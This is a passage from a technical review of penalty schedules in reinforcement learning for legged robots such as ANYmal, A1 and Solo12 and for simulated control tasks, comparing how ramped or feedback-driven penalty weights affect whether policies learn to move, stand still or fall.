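These results show that the whole training method produced efficient movement on a real machine, but not how much the penalty schedule contributed, because the paper has no controlled comparison of training with and without it. Hwangbo and colleagues did make such a comparison for the simulated motors. They replaced their learned motor model with an idealized one and then with a hand-built one, leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged, and both resulting policies fell before completing a single step. The equivalent test for the schedule would compare the original training with a run that keeps k at 1 from the start, with the disturbances handled identically in both.

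Such a test would need to record each policy's full-weight return as well as whether the robot moved. The hardware results can't replace those returns because speed, torque and power are only some of the quantities in the reward.

Lee and colleagues come closest to describing what happened without a schedule. They trained policies for righting the robot and for standing up, and reused the existing walking policy. Their penalties on torque, speed, acceleration and abrupt actions began near zero and increased during training. Without this schedule, they write, the learner converged to a local minimum "where it stops moving". They report the problem first-hand but give no number of runs, learning curves or returns, so their report doesn't show whether a better policy existed under the same weights.

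They tested their controller on the real robot in 100 trials. In half of them ANYmal started from a fallen position, and in the other half it was pushed while standing or walking. It fell more than 100 times and failed to recover only three times. Like the walking results, these results are evidence for the complete system and not for the schedule in particular.

Kim, Son and Lee (2021), in *Learning multiple gaits of quadruped robot using hierarchical reinforcement learning*, applied the same update rule to a simulated Laikago, a commercial quadruped, and trained with PPO instead of TRPO. They kept the starting value of 0.3 but used an exponent of 0.999, so the factor takes about 2,435 iterations to reach 0.90, three times as long as ANYmal's. They also put the factor inside the curve for turning errors, so these errors reduce the reward less early in training.

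Kim and colleagues say the schedule is meant to prevent the robot from learning "stopping behavior", which they call suboptimal, and they cite the good results of earlier work. Their experiments compare different gaits, and compare a controller that switches between gaits with one that does not. They did not train a robot without the schedule.

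## RMA and Solo12: robots that learn to stand still or to fall

A robot trained under heavy penalties may stop moving, or it may fall over and end the episode. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) report both outcomes for the same reward in *RMA*. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains a walking policy in simulation and a second network that infers conditions such as friction and payload from the robot's recent movements. They used it on Unitree's A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped, and trained the walking policy with ANYmal's penalty schedule.

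### RMA's ten reward terms

| Quantity | Weight per step | Scaled by k |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, counted up to 0.35 metres per second | +20 | no |
| Sideways speed squared, plus turning rate squared | −21 | no |
| Work done by the joints | −0.002 | yes |
| Change in ground force at the feet, squared | −0.02 | yes |
| Change in torque, squared | −0.001 | yes |
| Size of the action (the target joint angles), squared | −0.07 | yes |
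| Joint speed, squared | −0.002 | yes |
| Roll and pitch, squared | −1.5 | yes |
| Vertical speed, squared | −2 | yes |
| Speed of feet touching the ground, squared | −0.8 | yes |

The forward term grows in proportion to speed, adding 2 per step for each extra 0.1 metres per second, up to a maximum of 7. Unlike ANYmal's tracking reward, it has no flat stretch near zero speed.

The second term is a penalty, but k does not scale it, so it applies at full strength throughout training. Even at the highest rewarded speed, turning at more than 0.58 radians per second (33 degrees per second) cancels the whole forward reward. A robot that swings from side to side early in training can therefore lose reward by moving, however small k is.

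The penalties also shape the gait. In his thesis, *Rapid Adaptation for Robot Control*, which includes the RMA work, Kumar (2023) names energy minimization as his main way of shaping rewards. He reports that a reward for matching a target speed and an energy penalty can be enough to produce walking, trotting and galloping.

Kumar and colleagues start k at 0.03, a tenth of ANYmal's starting value of 0.3, and raise it with the same update rule and exponent, 0.997. k reaches 0.3 after about 356 iterations, 0.9 after about 1,167 and 0.99 after about 1,950. Training lasts 15,000 iterations, so the penalties are at 99 per cent or more of their full weight for about 87 per cent of it. If the final weights were above the collapse weight, the gait would have had about 13,000 iterations to decay.

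The published results also suggest that walking scores higher than standing under the full reward. In simulated tests with changing conditions, the finished controller averaged 5.22 per step from the first two terms. If the reported torque changes and ground impacts are in the same units as the reward, they subtract only 0.18. The other six penalties would have to total about 5 for walking to score below standing with no penalties. That is unlikely, since twelve joints moving at 3 radians per second add only 0.2. So when the learner failed without a schedule, it was probably because it never found the gaits that score higher than standing.

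### Standing in the main text, falling in the supplement

*RMA* says in its main text that an agent trained naively with the full reward "learns to stay in place" because of the penalties on joint movement. Its supplement says that the agent "learns to fall" because of the penalty terms. Neither passage reports the number of runs or the failed policy's return. The supplement's learning curves cover training with the multiplier, and Kumar and colleagues argue in the caption that without it the robot would have only negative experience at first. They also increased the variation in mass, friction and motor strength during training, so, as in the ANYmal work, the schedule was not the only thing that changed.

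The two accounts may describe different runs, or different stages of one run. The training set-up makes both plausible. An episode ends if the robot's height drops below 28 centimetres, or if it rolls by more than 0.4 radians or pitches by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The A1 is 35 centimetres tall, so a "fall" may be only a 7-centimetre dip. The published reward has no penalty for ending an episode early and no bonus for staying up.

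Standing still also incurs penalties during training, because of exploration noise. Kumar and colleagues kept the standard deviation of the actions above 0.2, so the policy could not avoid the penalties by becoming perfectly still. They give no unit, but if the limit is in radians, the robot's joint controller, which applies 55 newton-metres per radian of error, turns the noise into torque with a standard deviation of 11 newton-metres. The penalty for changes in torque is the squared change from one step to the next, summed over twelve joints and multiplied by 0.001, so it would average 2.9 per step.

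At full weight, a robot trying to stand would lose about 2.9 per step, and it could stop the loss by dipping below the height limit. With k at 0.03, the loss is only 0.09 per step, which the robot could offset by creeping forward at half a centimetre per second. These figures are rough because they ignore how the joints give under the changing torque, but they make the supplement's account plausible, since an unskilled learner could do better under this reward by falling than by standing. Without noise, the same policy might stay where it is.

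### When falling gives the higher return

Suppose an unskilled robot loses 0.05 per step whatever it tries. With RMA's discount factor of 0.998 and its limit of 1,000 steps, staying up for the whole episode returns:

−0.05 × (1 − 0.998^1000) / (1 − 0.998) ≈ −21.6

Falling at step 20 returns:

−0.05 × (1 − 0.998^20) / (1 − 0.998) ≈ −1.0

Falling is better by about 20.6. A fixed penalty for falling removes the incentive to fall only if it is larger than about 21. The penalty must slightly exceed the difference because it arrives at step 20 and is discounted.

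That threshold depends on the other reward terms and the discount factor. If the robot loses 0.1 per step, the threshold doubles to about 43. If the discount factor is 0.99, later losses count for much less and a penalty of 5 is enough. Hwangbo and colleagues fixed ANYmal's termination cost at 1 and adjusted the other terms, reasoning that only the ratios between the terms matter.

How training handles the time limit also matters. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) separate episodes that end in a fall from those that run out of time. When time runs out, their code adds an estimate of the rewards the robot would have gone on to collect, which raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent in their tests. In the example above, staying up would be worth −25 instead of −21.6, because the losses no longer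 stop at step 1,000, and the fall penalty would have to exceed 25.

Designers could also remove the incentive to fall entirely by letting fallen robots lie there until the time limit. But *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, reports that without early termination, the early data consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground, and the network uses much of its capacity to model this. In that method, a character that falls receives zero reward for the rest of the episode. This discourages falling when the rewards the character would miss are positive, but when they are negative, falling increases its total reward.

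### Four guards and their side effects

The mildest safeguard is to limit how bad the task term can get, as ANYmal's tracking curve does. Lee and colleagues also bounded the costs of their recovery controller, because otherwise an agent often does better by ending the episode than by exploring. A robot standing still under a command of 1 metre per second would lose 10 per second with an unbounded cost of 10 times the speed error, but it gains 0.18 under ANYmal's bounded curve.

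Another drawback of the curve, besides its flat stretch near standing, is that it bounds only the task term. The torque and joint-speed penalties grow with the square of the movement, so a robot that thrashes hard enough still gets a negative total reward.

Clipping replaces any negative total reward with zero. The option comes from legged_gym, the training code that Rudin and colleagues released, although their paper does not discuss it. With clipping, every further step is worth at least zero, so a robot can never gain by ending an episode. Clipping also works a little like a penalty schedule. Once the penalties cancel out the task reward, further penalties have no effect, so the penalties count in full only after the robot has learned to walk well.

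But clipping discards information about the robot's worst steps. A small stumble and a violent one both score zero, so the reward gives no incentive to reduce a violent stumble to a small one. Clipping can also reverse the order of two policies. If one policy alternates between +1 and −3, its average is −1, but after clipping it is +0.5. A policy that earns 0.4 at every step now scores lower than the first, although it scored much higher before clipping.

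A survival bonus adds a fixed amount b for every step the robot stays up. In the example, any bonus above 0.05 makes staying up score higher than falling. Without a time limit, the bonus ranks policies exactly as a fall penalty of b/(1 − γ) would, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.998, a bonus of 0.05 is equivalent to a fall penalty of 25, and a bonus of 0.75 to a penalty of 375.

A large bonus can make standing still more rewarding than walking, because walking risks a fall. Suppose standing earns only the bonus b per step, while walking earns g more per step but carries a probability p of falling at each step. Walking has the higher expected return only if g/b is greater than 499p. If g is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.75, a robot that falls more often than about once in 750 steps does better by standing still. With a bonus of 0.1, it can fall as often as once in 100 steps and still gain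 by walking. A large penalty for falling can also lead a robot to stand still instead of risking a fall.

The last safeguard replaces the sum with a product, such as T × exp(−P), where T is the total task reward and P is the weighted total of the penalties. Researchers usually trace this form in legged robotics to *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022). As long as T is positive, the product is too, so the robot only loses future reward by falling.

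An invented set of values shows how differently these rules treat the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | T | P | Plain sum | Clipped at zero | Bonus of 1 | T × exp(−P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking well | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| Standing still | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Stumbling forward | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Flailing | 0.6 | 3.0 | −2.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.03 |
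| Each step after a fall | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the stumbling and flailing robots would both score higher by falling. Clipping removes that incentive but gives both robots the same score. The bonus makes stumbling score higher than falling, but it is too small to do the same for flailing. Only the product gives both robots positive scores and ranks stumbling above flailing. In all four columns, however, standing still scores higher than stumbling forward, so a robot that has learned to stumble forward still has an incentive to stop.

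The product can remove that reason too if standing earns no task reward. In the one-variable model, changing the score to 4x³/(1 + x³) × exp(−w·x²) eliminates the barrier at every weight. At w = 2.5, where the additive score drives every learner to zero, a learner that starts with any movement climbs to about 0.68 and stays there. The drawback is that no penalty, however large, can then make inaction the best policy, even if the designer would rather have the robot stand still than move dangerously. Penalties also have less effect when T is small, so a robot that is failing at its task gains little by reducing them.

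Several of these devices are still in use. Qian and colleagues' 2026 reward combines a bounded speed curve with a fall penalty, and the 2026 paper on torque-driven walking uses a survival bonus. LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework built on legged_gym, keeps most of the older code's conventions. In June 2026 its settings page, *legged robot config*, still turned on the option to use only positive rewards by default.

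### Solo12: penalties that start at zero

Solo12 is a light, open-source quadruped with twelve motors. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Michel Aractingi and colleagues observed that the robot may neglect the reward for following speed commands and learn to stand still, since standing "optimizes several penalty terms". This observation alone does not show whether a better policy existed.

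Their reward is the simplest version of the schedule:

r = r_vel − k × r_pen

The tracking reward r_vel is a bounded curve, and r_pen adds up penalties for low steps, slipping feet, tilting, vertical motion, departures from the standing pose, jerky targets and power loss. The factor k rises linearly from 0 to 1, so training begins with no penalties.

Aractingi and colleagues also use a second schedule, which scales the sensor noise and the commanded speeds by a factor that starts at zero and rises more slowly than k. The penalties are therefore lowest when the commands require almost no movement, and they approach full weight while the commands are still slow.

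When commands are limited to 30 per cent of their full range, a robot that never moves collects about 88 per cent of the maximum tracking reward on average. Its share falls to about 32 per cent once the commands cover the full range, up to 1.5 metres per second forwards or backwards. Much of the incentive to walk therefore arrives after the penalties have grown. The method still worked, perhaps because slow commands are easier to learn from.

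### What Solo12 pays for power

The power penalty estimates the energy that each motor wastes. For a joint with torque τ and speed q̇, the friction torque is:

τ_f = 0.0477 × sign(q̇) + 0.000135 × q̇

The loss in watts is then:

τ_f × q̇ + (τ + τ_f)² / 4.81

The first part of the loss is friction, and the second is heat in the motor's coils. The penalty adds the losses of all twelve joints and multiplies the sum by a weight. A motionless joint holding 1 newton-metre loses 0.21 watts, entirely as heat, so standing still is also penalized. If the joint moves at 5 radians per second with the same torque, it loses about 0.47 watts.

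Aractingi and colleagues trained policies with different weights on this term and tested each in simulation for five seconds at 1.5 metres per second, the fastest forward command.

| Weight on power loss | Average power (watts) | Speed error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 16.2 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 0.141 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
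| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |
| Separate penalties on torque, joint speed and acceleration | 15.5 | 0.122 |

Raising the power penalty's weight from 0 to 1 cuts power by 23 per cent and adds only 0.013 metres per second of velocity error. Raising it from 10 to 20 saves another 2.2 watts but adds 0.077 metres per second of error. Aractingi and colleagues preferred weights of 3 to 4, which save more than 30 per cent of power. A weight of 2 matches the tracking of the three separate penalties and uses less power, although the test measures power, which is what the power penalty targets.

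They write that the reward becomes ill-defined and training fails at weights above 10, yet their results include a policy trained at 20. That policy was clearly not idle, since a robot standing still would have had an error of about 1.5. Across the weights in the table, a heavier penalty made the robot use less energy and walk less accurately, but there was no weight at which it suddenly stopped moving. The table doesn't show whether training without the schedule would have worked at the same weights.

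### A comparison with three runs each

Unlike the ANYmal and RMA papers, the Solo12 paper compares training with and without the schedule, using three runs of each. Without the schedule, learning was slower, and the average reward levelled off lower and varied more between runs. A breakdown by reward term shows that in these runs the robot kept its penalties low but followed the speed commands poorly.

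The scheduled runs scored higher both at the start, when k was still low, and at the end. The final scores are more informative because k has reached 1 by then, so both versions are scored with the full weights. The other runs had therefore missed policies that score higher under the same reward. For Solo12, as for RMA, the evidence favours a failure of search over a reward under which inaction scores best.

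Three runs is a small sample, and poor tracking does not necessarily mean that the robot stood still. Aractingi and colleagues also say in one place that the unscheduled runs had no curriculum and in another that they had no reward curriculum, so it is unclear whether those runs kept the scaling of noise and commands.

The researchers also trained a version on the tracking reward alone. It followed the commands as well as the reward could measure, but it scored very low when they included the penalties. A policy that has just finished the penalty-free phase may therefore be far from one that the full reward favours.

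## Later walking robots: weights raised by the clock and by performance

Solo12's penalty factor rises linearly and ANYmal's follows a fixed curve, so both depend only on how long training has run. Some later designers have kept this approach. Others raise the penalties when the robot succeeds and lower them when it fails. This gives a robot that learns slowly more time, but the penalties may never reach the weights in the published reward table.

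### Penalties that start at a set iteration

The simplest clock-driven rule is a linear ramp like Solo12's. If j is the current iteration and J is the iteration at which the penalties should reach full weight, the penalty factor is:

k = min(1, j/J)

A staged schedule replaces the ramp with a jump from a low value k₀:

k = k₀ while j < J, and k = 1 from then on

Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, use staged schedules for a 23.5-kilogram bicycle robot that jumps onto tables, does flips and gets up from lying upside down. They train separate policies for different kinds of stunt, each with its own schedule. For getting up, the weights on torque, joint speed and abrupt actions are 10⁻¹² for the first 2,000 iterations, which effectively turns those penalties off, and then switch to their full values, mostly 0.0001. The jumping policy trains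 for 30,000 iterations, and its penalties on torque and on abrupt head and neck actions start at iteration 5,000.

These penalties are small even at full weight. In the jumping policy, a total torque of 100 newton-metres subtracts 0.01 per step, while staying up adds 10 and being at the goal adds 6. Penalties this small are very unlikely to have made standing still the better choice, so delaying them probably had little effect on whether the robot moved.

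Any clock-driven rule requires guessing how long learning will take, and Fahmi and colleagues needed two different guesses within one project. If the weight rises too early, the learner in the one-variable model is pushed back to zero, and if it rises too late, the robot wastes training on a style of movement that it then has to change.

For bunny hops, three-point turns and flips, Fahmi and colleagues keep several penalties off until the robot first completes the whole reference motion, then apply them in full. Some of these penalties are large for hops and turns. If the main task term rewards progress along the path, as its description implies, moving at 2.5 metres per second gives a reward of about 10 per step. Bending the head joint 0.05 radians (3 degrees) past its upper limit incurs a penalty of 10, which would cancel that reward. Before the first success, the robot can exceed the limit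 without this penalty.

This trigger works only once, so the penalties stay on even if the robot later loses the skill. In their ablation studies, Fahmi and colleagues vary the heights and positions of the tables and the heights of the hops, but they don't compare training with and without the delayed penalties.

### Raising and lowering the penalties after each episode

A single time-based schedule is harder to set when many different robots must learn. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes training on 1,012 computer-generated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The researchers train a separate walking policy for each robot, then train one network to imitate those policies. Humanoids train for 42,500 iterations and the other robots for 17,500.

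The penalty factor starts at zero and changes after every episode:

k ← min(1, k + 0.01) after a success

k ← max(0, k − 0.01) after a failure

An episode succeeds if the robot doesn't fall and its average error in following the commanded forward and sideways velocity is below 0.4 metres per second. The factor multiplies all the penalty weights and the random variation in the simulation, such as changes in friction and sudden pushes, so a robot that performs poorly gets an easier environment as well as lower penalties.

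The table below shows an invented run of five episodes, starting at k = 0.30. The full weight on the squared error in body height is 30, and the strongest push in each direction changes the robot's velocity by 1 metre per second.

| Episode | Result | k afterwards | Weight on height error | Strongest push (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.30 | 9.0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Stays up, velocity error 0.25 | 0.31 | 9.3 | 0.31 |
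| 2 | Stays up, velocity error 0.35 | 0.32 | 9.6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Falls after a push | 0.31 | 9.3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Stays up, velocity error 0.50 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Stays up, velocity error 0.30 | 0.31 | 9.3 | 0.31 |

In episode 4, the robot stays upright but follows the command too poorly, so the penalties decrease as they would after a fall.

Training runs 4,096 simulated copies of each robot at once, and each copy has its own k. Each iteration collects 24 steps from every copy, so a full episode of 1,000 steps takes about 42 iterations. A copy that never fails needs about 4,200 iterations to reach full penalties (k = 1). If every episode ran to its time limit, each copy of a four-legged robot would complete 420 episodes during training and would have to succeed in about 62 per cent of them to reach k = 1 by the end.

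The weight can drop much faster than it rises, because a fall ends the episode early. If a robot keeps falling after 2 seconds, the weight can drop by 0.10 in the 20 seconds that one successful episode takes to raise it by 0.01.

Starting the weights at zero also means that exploration noise incurs no smoothness penalties at first. At full weight, by the same calculation as for the imagined robot, these penalties would subtract 0.96 per step, about half of the reward that perfect tracking adds over standing still when the command is 1 metre per second.

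The researchers write that raising the penalties from zero makes training less sensitive to their exact weights. A plausible reason is that if a designer sets every penalty twice as high as the robots can tolerate, k can settle near 0.5, and the robots then train with roughly the weights they needed. But k scales all the penalties together, so it can't correct the balance between them. If the torque penalty is far too high and the others are about right, the rule can reduce it only by reducing the others too.

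The same set of weights worked for all 1,012 robots, although the researchers later changed four of them for the humanoids to improve their gait. This fits the claim, but the schedule may not be the reason, because the reward also averages joint penalties over the joints and foot penalties over the feet, which makes one set of weights suit different bodies. The researchers tested how the number and variety of training robots affect performance on new ones, but didn't compare this schedule with fixed penalties.

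### What counts as success

How well a performance-driven rule detects inaction depends on its measure of performance. In the embodiment study's velocity test, a robot that stands still fails if the command is 1 metre per second but passes if it is slower than 0.4 metres per second. If each episode had one forward command, drawn evenly from ANYmal's range of −1 to 1 metre per second, an idle robot would pass 40 per cent of the time. It would still fail more often than it passed, so its penalty weights would drift down to zero.

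Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GeCCo*, use a test that an idle robot can't pass. They train the ANYmal D to place its feet on chosen spots and hold them there for a chosen time. One set of targets for the feet is a stage. Completing at least 10 stages by the end of an episode raises the curriculum level by one, and completing fewer than 5 lowers it by one. The level determines the penalty factor:

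k = 0.25 × level

A robot at level 3 that completes 12 stages moves up to level 4, and k rises from 0.75 to 1. If it completes 7 stages in the next episode, nothing changes. If it then completes only 4, it drops back to level 3 and k returns to 0.75. The gap between the two thresholds keeps k steady when performance falls between them. These steps in k are much larger than the 0.01 steps in the embodiment study, so a policy has less chance to adapt between them.

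Here k scales only the penalties for putting feet in the wrong place and for moving them off the right one. The weights on energy use and abrupt actions stay fixed, and a separate penalty on fast foot movements starts at a later level. The penalty for moving one foot off its target is 5 points per step at level 1 and 20 at level 4, which is enough to cancel the full reward per step for staying alive and holding the body at the right height.

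When a new target appears, Atanassov and colleagues temporarily waive the penalty for a foot that stays on its old target. Otherwise, the robot would receive a large penalty as soon as its instructions changed. But the waiver also makes staying put safer than stepping to the wrong place. While the robot is still learning to step, starting k at zero removes this disadvantage of moving. An episode also ends if the robot does not progress to the next stage within 8 seconds, so a robot that stands still soon stops earning rewards for staying alive.

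Atanassov and colleagues ran ablations on terrain information, mirrored training data and how they chose the foot targets, but not on the penalty schedule.

Episode length is a weaker test for inaction. *OmniH2O* (2024) uses it in training a humanoid to copy a human operator's movements. The rule multiplies the penalty factor by a number very close to 1:

k ← 0.9999 × k if the average episode length is below 40

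k ← 1.0001 × k if it is above 120

k stays the same between the two thresholds. It applies to any reward term that is negative at a given step, and positive terms keep their full weight.

The rule changes k very gradually. Doubling k, for example from 0.5 to 1, takes 6,932 increases. If the average episode length then stays below 40 for 1,000 updates, k falls from 1 to about 0.905. Because the rule only multiplies, k must start above zero and can never reach it. The rule also doesn't stop k at 1, so training code needs a separate cap if the listed weights are meant to be the maximum.

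The thresholds are also low for a robot that has learned to balance. If they count control steps, and the robot takes 50 per second, they correspond to 0.8 and 2.4 seconds. The rule therefore lowers the penalties for a robot that falls almost immediately, but starts raising them again once it can stay up for a few seconds.

A robot that stands still can stay up for much longer than that. If only falls ended an episode, the rule would count an idle robot as a success and keep raising its penalties, which would discourage movement even more. Ending episodes when the robot strays too far from the motion it should copy prevents this, because an idle robot's episodes are then short too. An episode-length rule therefore depends on early termination to detect inaction, while the rules in *GeCCo* and the embodiment study measure task performance directly.

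### When the penalties settle below full weight

In the one-variable model, a learner that has stopped restarts only when the weight is close to zero. The embodiment study's rule can lower k that far, but slowly. If a robot is idle at k = 0.5, it would need 50 more failures than successes to bring k back to zero. This would take about 2,100 iterations if the robot failed every episode by standing still until the time limit. A good rule should therefore respond to declining performance before the robot stops.

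In the same model, a clock-driven ramp to an intended final weight of 2.5 ends in collapse. If a feedback rule responds in time, raising the weight in small steps while movement is at least 1 and lowering it otherwise, the weight settles near 1.5, where the learner's best movement is exactly 1.

The success test has kept this learner's penalty weight below the intended 2.5. The learner keeps moving and scores 0.5 at the weight it trains with, but at 2.5 it would score −0.5, which is worse than the zero for standing still.

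A feedback rule can also lose some performance when the intended weight is reasonable. At a final weight of 2, a slow ramp leaves the learner moving at 0.84 with a score of 0.08. The feedback rule again stops at a weight of 1.5 and a movement of 1, and that policy scores zero at a weight of 2. To check for this on a real robot, an engineer needs to record the final value of k and the policy's full-weight return.

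In *Investigating The Influence Of Curriculum Learning On Quadrupedal Parkour*, Magnus, Arenz and Bohlinger report such final values. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2 to climb boxes and used a single factor to set the box height, the random variation in the simulation and the penalties. Raising the factor from zero to one raises the maximum box height from 2 to 45 centimetres and the penalties from nothing to full strength.

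The factor rises by 1/200 if the robot reaches all three waypoints. It falls by the same amount if the robot misses a waypoint and covers less than 90 per cent of the route. Only episodes with the current highest box count change the factor, so the robot can't raise its penalties by repeating easy climbs. An idle robot covers no distance, so its factor falls.

Magnus and colleagues trained four versions for 3 billion steps each to see which parts of the schedule helped. The box height changed with the factor in all four, but the random variation and the penalties did so only in some. The box heights below are derived from the final factors.

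| What the factor scaled besides box height | Final average factor | Highest box at that factor | Final penalties, share of full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation and penalties | 0.93 | 42 cm | 93% |
| Random variation only | 0.86 | 39 cm | 100% |
| Penalties only | 0.69 | 32 cm | 69% |
| Neither | 0.71 | 33 cm | 100% |

The full schedule ended 31 per cent higher than the version with neither part, but most of that gain came from scaling the random variation. Scaling the penalties added 0.07 when the random variation was also scaled and made almost no difference when it wasn't. The lasting benefit may be smaller than 0.07, because the version that scaled only the random variation was apparently still improving when training ended, while the full schedule had levelled off after about 1.35 billion steps.

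The benefit was clearer early in training, when the version that scaled only the penalties progressed faster than either version with fixed penalties. Magnus and colleagues conclude that lower penalties help early exploration but don't directly affect the final level.

The penalties-only version also settled well below full weight. It trained with lower penalties than the version with neither part, yet climbed boxes of about the same height. Magnus and colleagues compare the policies by box height and success rate, so their results don't show how the four would rank on full-weight return. If the penalties-only policy moves more roughly than the others, its full-weight return could be the lowest.

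None of the four versions ended in inaction, even though two had full penalties from the first step. On this task, the penalty schedule sped up learning but wasn't needed for the robot to learn to move. This may be because the task term rewards speed towards the next waypoint in proportion, up to the target speed. Even a slight movement in the right direction earns some reward, so the robot is less likely to settle on standing still. The boxes also start at 2 centimetres, so the robot can collect this reward by walking before it has to climb.

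## A controlled comparison on 17 simulated tasks

Unlike the walking studies, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) compares returns at full penalty weight with and without a schedule across 17 different simulated tasks, using two learning algorithms. On a few tasks the schedule turned an idle policy into a skilled one, on most it changed little, and on some it lowered the score.

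Two 2025 papers by Freitag, Ceder and colleagues tested earlier versions of the method. *Sample-Efficient Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* tried it on a simulated mobile robot, where it raised the success rate from 42 to 66 per cent over ten runs of each method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, a workshop paper, also reports tests on 15 standard control tasks, with four runs of each method.

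### From the task alone to the full reward

The 2026 study divides the reward into a base part, which pays for the task, and an auxiliary part, which covers matters such as effort and smoothness:

r = (1 − w) × base + w × auxiliary

Raising w lowers the weight on the task and raises the weight on the auxiliary terms, which keeps the overall size of the reward stable. The ranking of policies depends on the ratio w/(1 − w), which serves as the penalty factor k. This ratio is 1/3 at w = 0.25, 1 at w = 0.5 and 3 at w = 0.75, so raising w from 0.25 to 0.75 makes the penalties nine times as heavy relative to the task.

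Training starts at w = 0, with no auxiliary terms, and stays there until the task reward levels off. To detect this, the program averages the task reward over the last 1,000 steps, smooths the result over 20 such averages, and fits a line to the 75 most recent values with a method that limits the influence of outliers. The second stage begins once the slope has stayed below 0.001 for ten checks and the task reward exceeds 1.5 times what a random policy earned in the first 10,000 steps. The reward threshold is needed because the curve is also flat before the policy starts to improve.

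The threshold is fairly loose. If each value covers a separate 1,000 steps, a learner that gains less than 0.1 per 100,000 steps counts as having levelled off, on tasks whose maximum reward is 1 per step.

In the second stage, w rises linearly to its target over 200,000 steps and then stays there. The relative penalty rises faster towards the end because of the ratio. With a target of 0.75, it reaches only 0.6 halfway through and 3 at the end. The rule checks performance only once, before the penalties start, so it never lowers them if the robot stops moving. Every run that enters the second stage early enough therefore finishes at the intended weight, while runs under the feedback rules for walking robots can settle below it.

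SAC and TD3 also reuse old experience by training on random samples from a replay buffer, a memory of past steps. Freitag and colleagues store the base and auxiliary rewards separately and combine them using the current w only when the learner draws a sample. For example, a stored step with a base reward of 0.8 and an auxiliary reward of −0.6 counts as 0.8 during the first stage, 0.45 when w reaches 0.25 and 0.1 when w reaches 0.5. TRPO and PPO learn from fresh data, so they can't reuse stored steps this way.

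### The tasks and their penalties

Twelve of the 17 tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with simple goals, such as running on two legs, swimming to a target or spinning an object with a finger. The original task reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step. Freitag and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the actions and set its target weight to 0.5.

Four more tasks use a robot arm in the simulator ManiSkill3. The arm has to pick up a cube, stand a peg upright, pull a cube, or pull a cube with a tool. The penalties apply to large actions, abrupt changes between actions and abrupt changes in joint speed.

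In the last task, a mobile robot drives to a goal past fixed and moving obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for arriving and a small reward for progress. The auxiliary terms favour a speed of 1.2, gentle acceleration and staying near a planned path. Each term ranges from −1 to 1 rather than −1 to 0, because a robot that could only lose reward from these terms might learn to crash at once, just as an unskilled walker learns to fall.

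For each task and algorithm, three runs used the schedule and three used the target weight from the start. Freitag and colleagues used the same schedule settings on every task. Training lasted 2 million steps, or 1 million for the mobile robot, and the scores below are averages over the last 50,000 steps.

### Large gains on a few tasks

On the arm tasks at w = 0.25, the schedule raised the success rate from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent. The mobile robot's success rate rose from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent, averaged over target weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On the DeepMind Control tasks, the average task reward rose from 0.419 to 0.594, but the average full-weight reward rose only from 0.637 to 0.690.

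The full-weight averages combine very different results from individual tasks. The table gives the average reward per step at the target weight for nine of the 17 tasks. The mobile robot's figures are for w = 0.75.

| Task | SAC, no schedule | SAC, schedule | TD3, no schedule | TD3, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-spin | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Pull a cube with a tool | 0.00 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
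| Cheetah-run | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Walker-run | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Mobile robot | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Reacher-easy | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Fish-swim | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Finger-turn-easy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Pull a cube | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Across all 17 tasks and both algorithms, the schedule scored higher in 21 comparisons, lower in 10 and the same in three. About nine tenths of the net gain on the DeepMind Control tasks comes from finger-spin, walker-run and cheetah-run. On the arm tasks, the entire net gain comes from pulling a cube with a tool, because the gains and losses on the other three cancel out.

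The workshop paper's explanation for this pattern is that a schedule helps when the task is learnable but the penalties discourage the movements needed to learn it. In a task such as balancing a pole on a cart, small actions work well anyway, so the penalty does little harm and a schedule can't improve much. If the learner can't do the task even without penalties, a schedule won't help either. The same reasoning may partly explain why a truck-driving study, described in the next section, found little benefit.

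On the arm tasks, the success rate improved more broadly than the reward. Going from never to always succeeding at pulling a cube with a tool would account for only 25 of the 35.5 percentage points gained, so other tasks must have contributed too. Freitag and colleagues write that the schedule was never worse on task reward or success except on finger-turn-easy. Yet on pulling a cube without a tool, the full-weight reward fell under both algorithms. A designer may well prefer the scheduled policies there, even though they score lower on the stated reward.

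### What the scores reveal about idle policies

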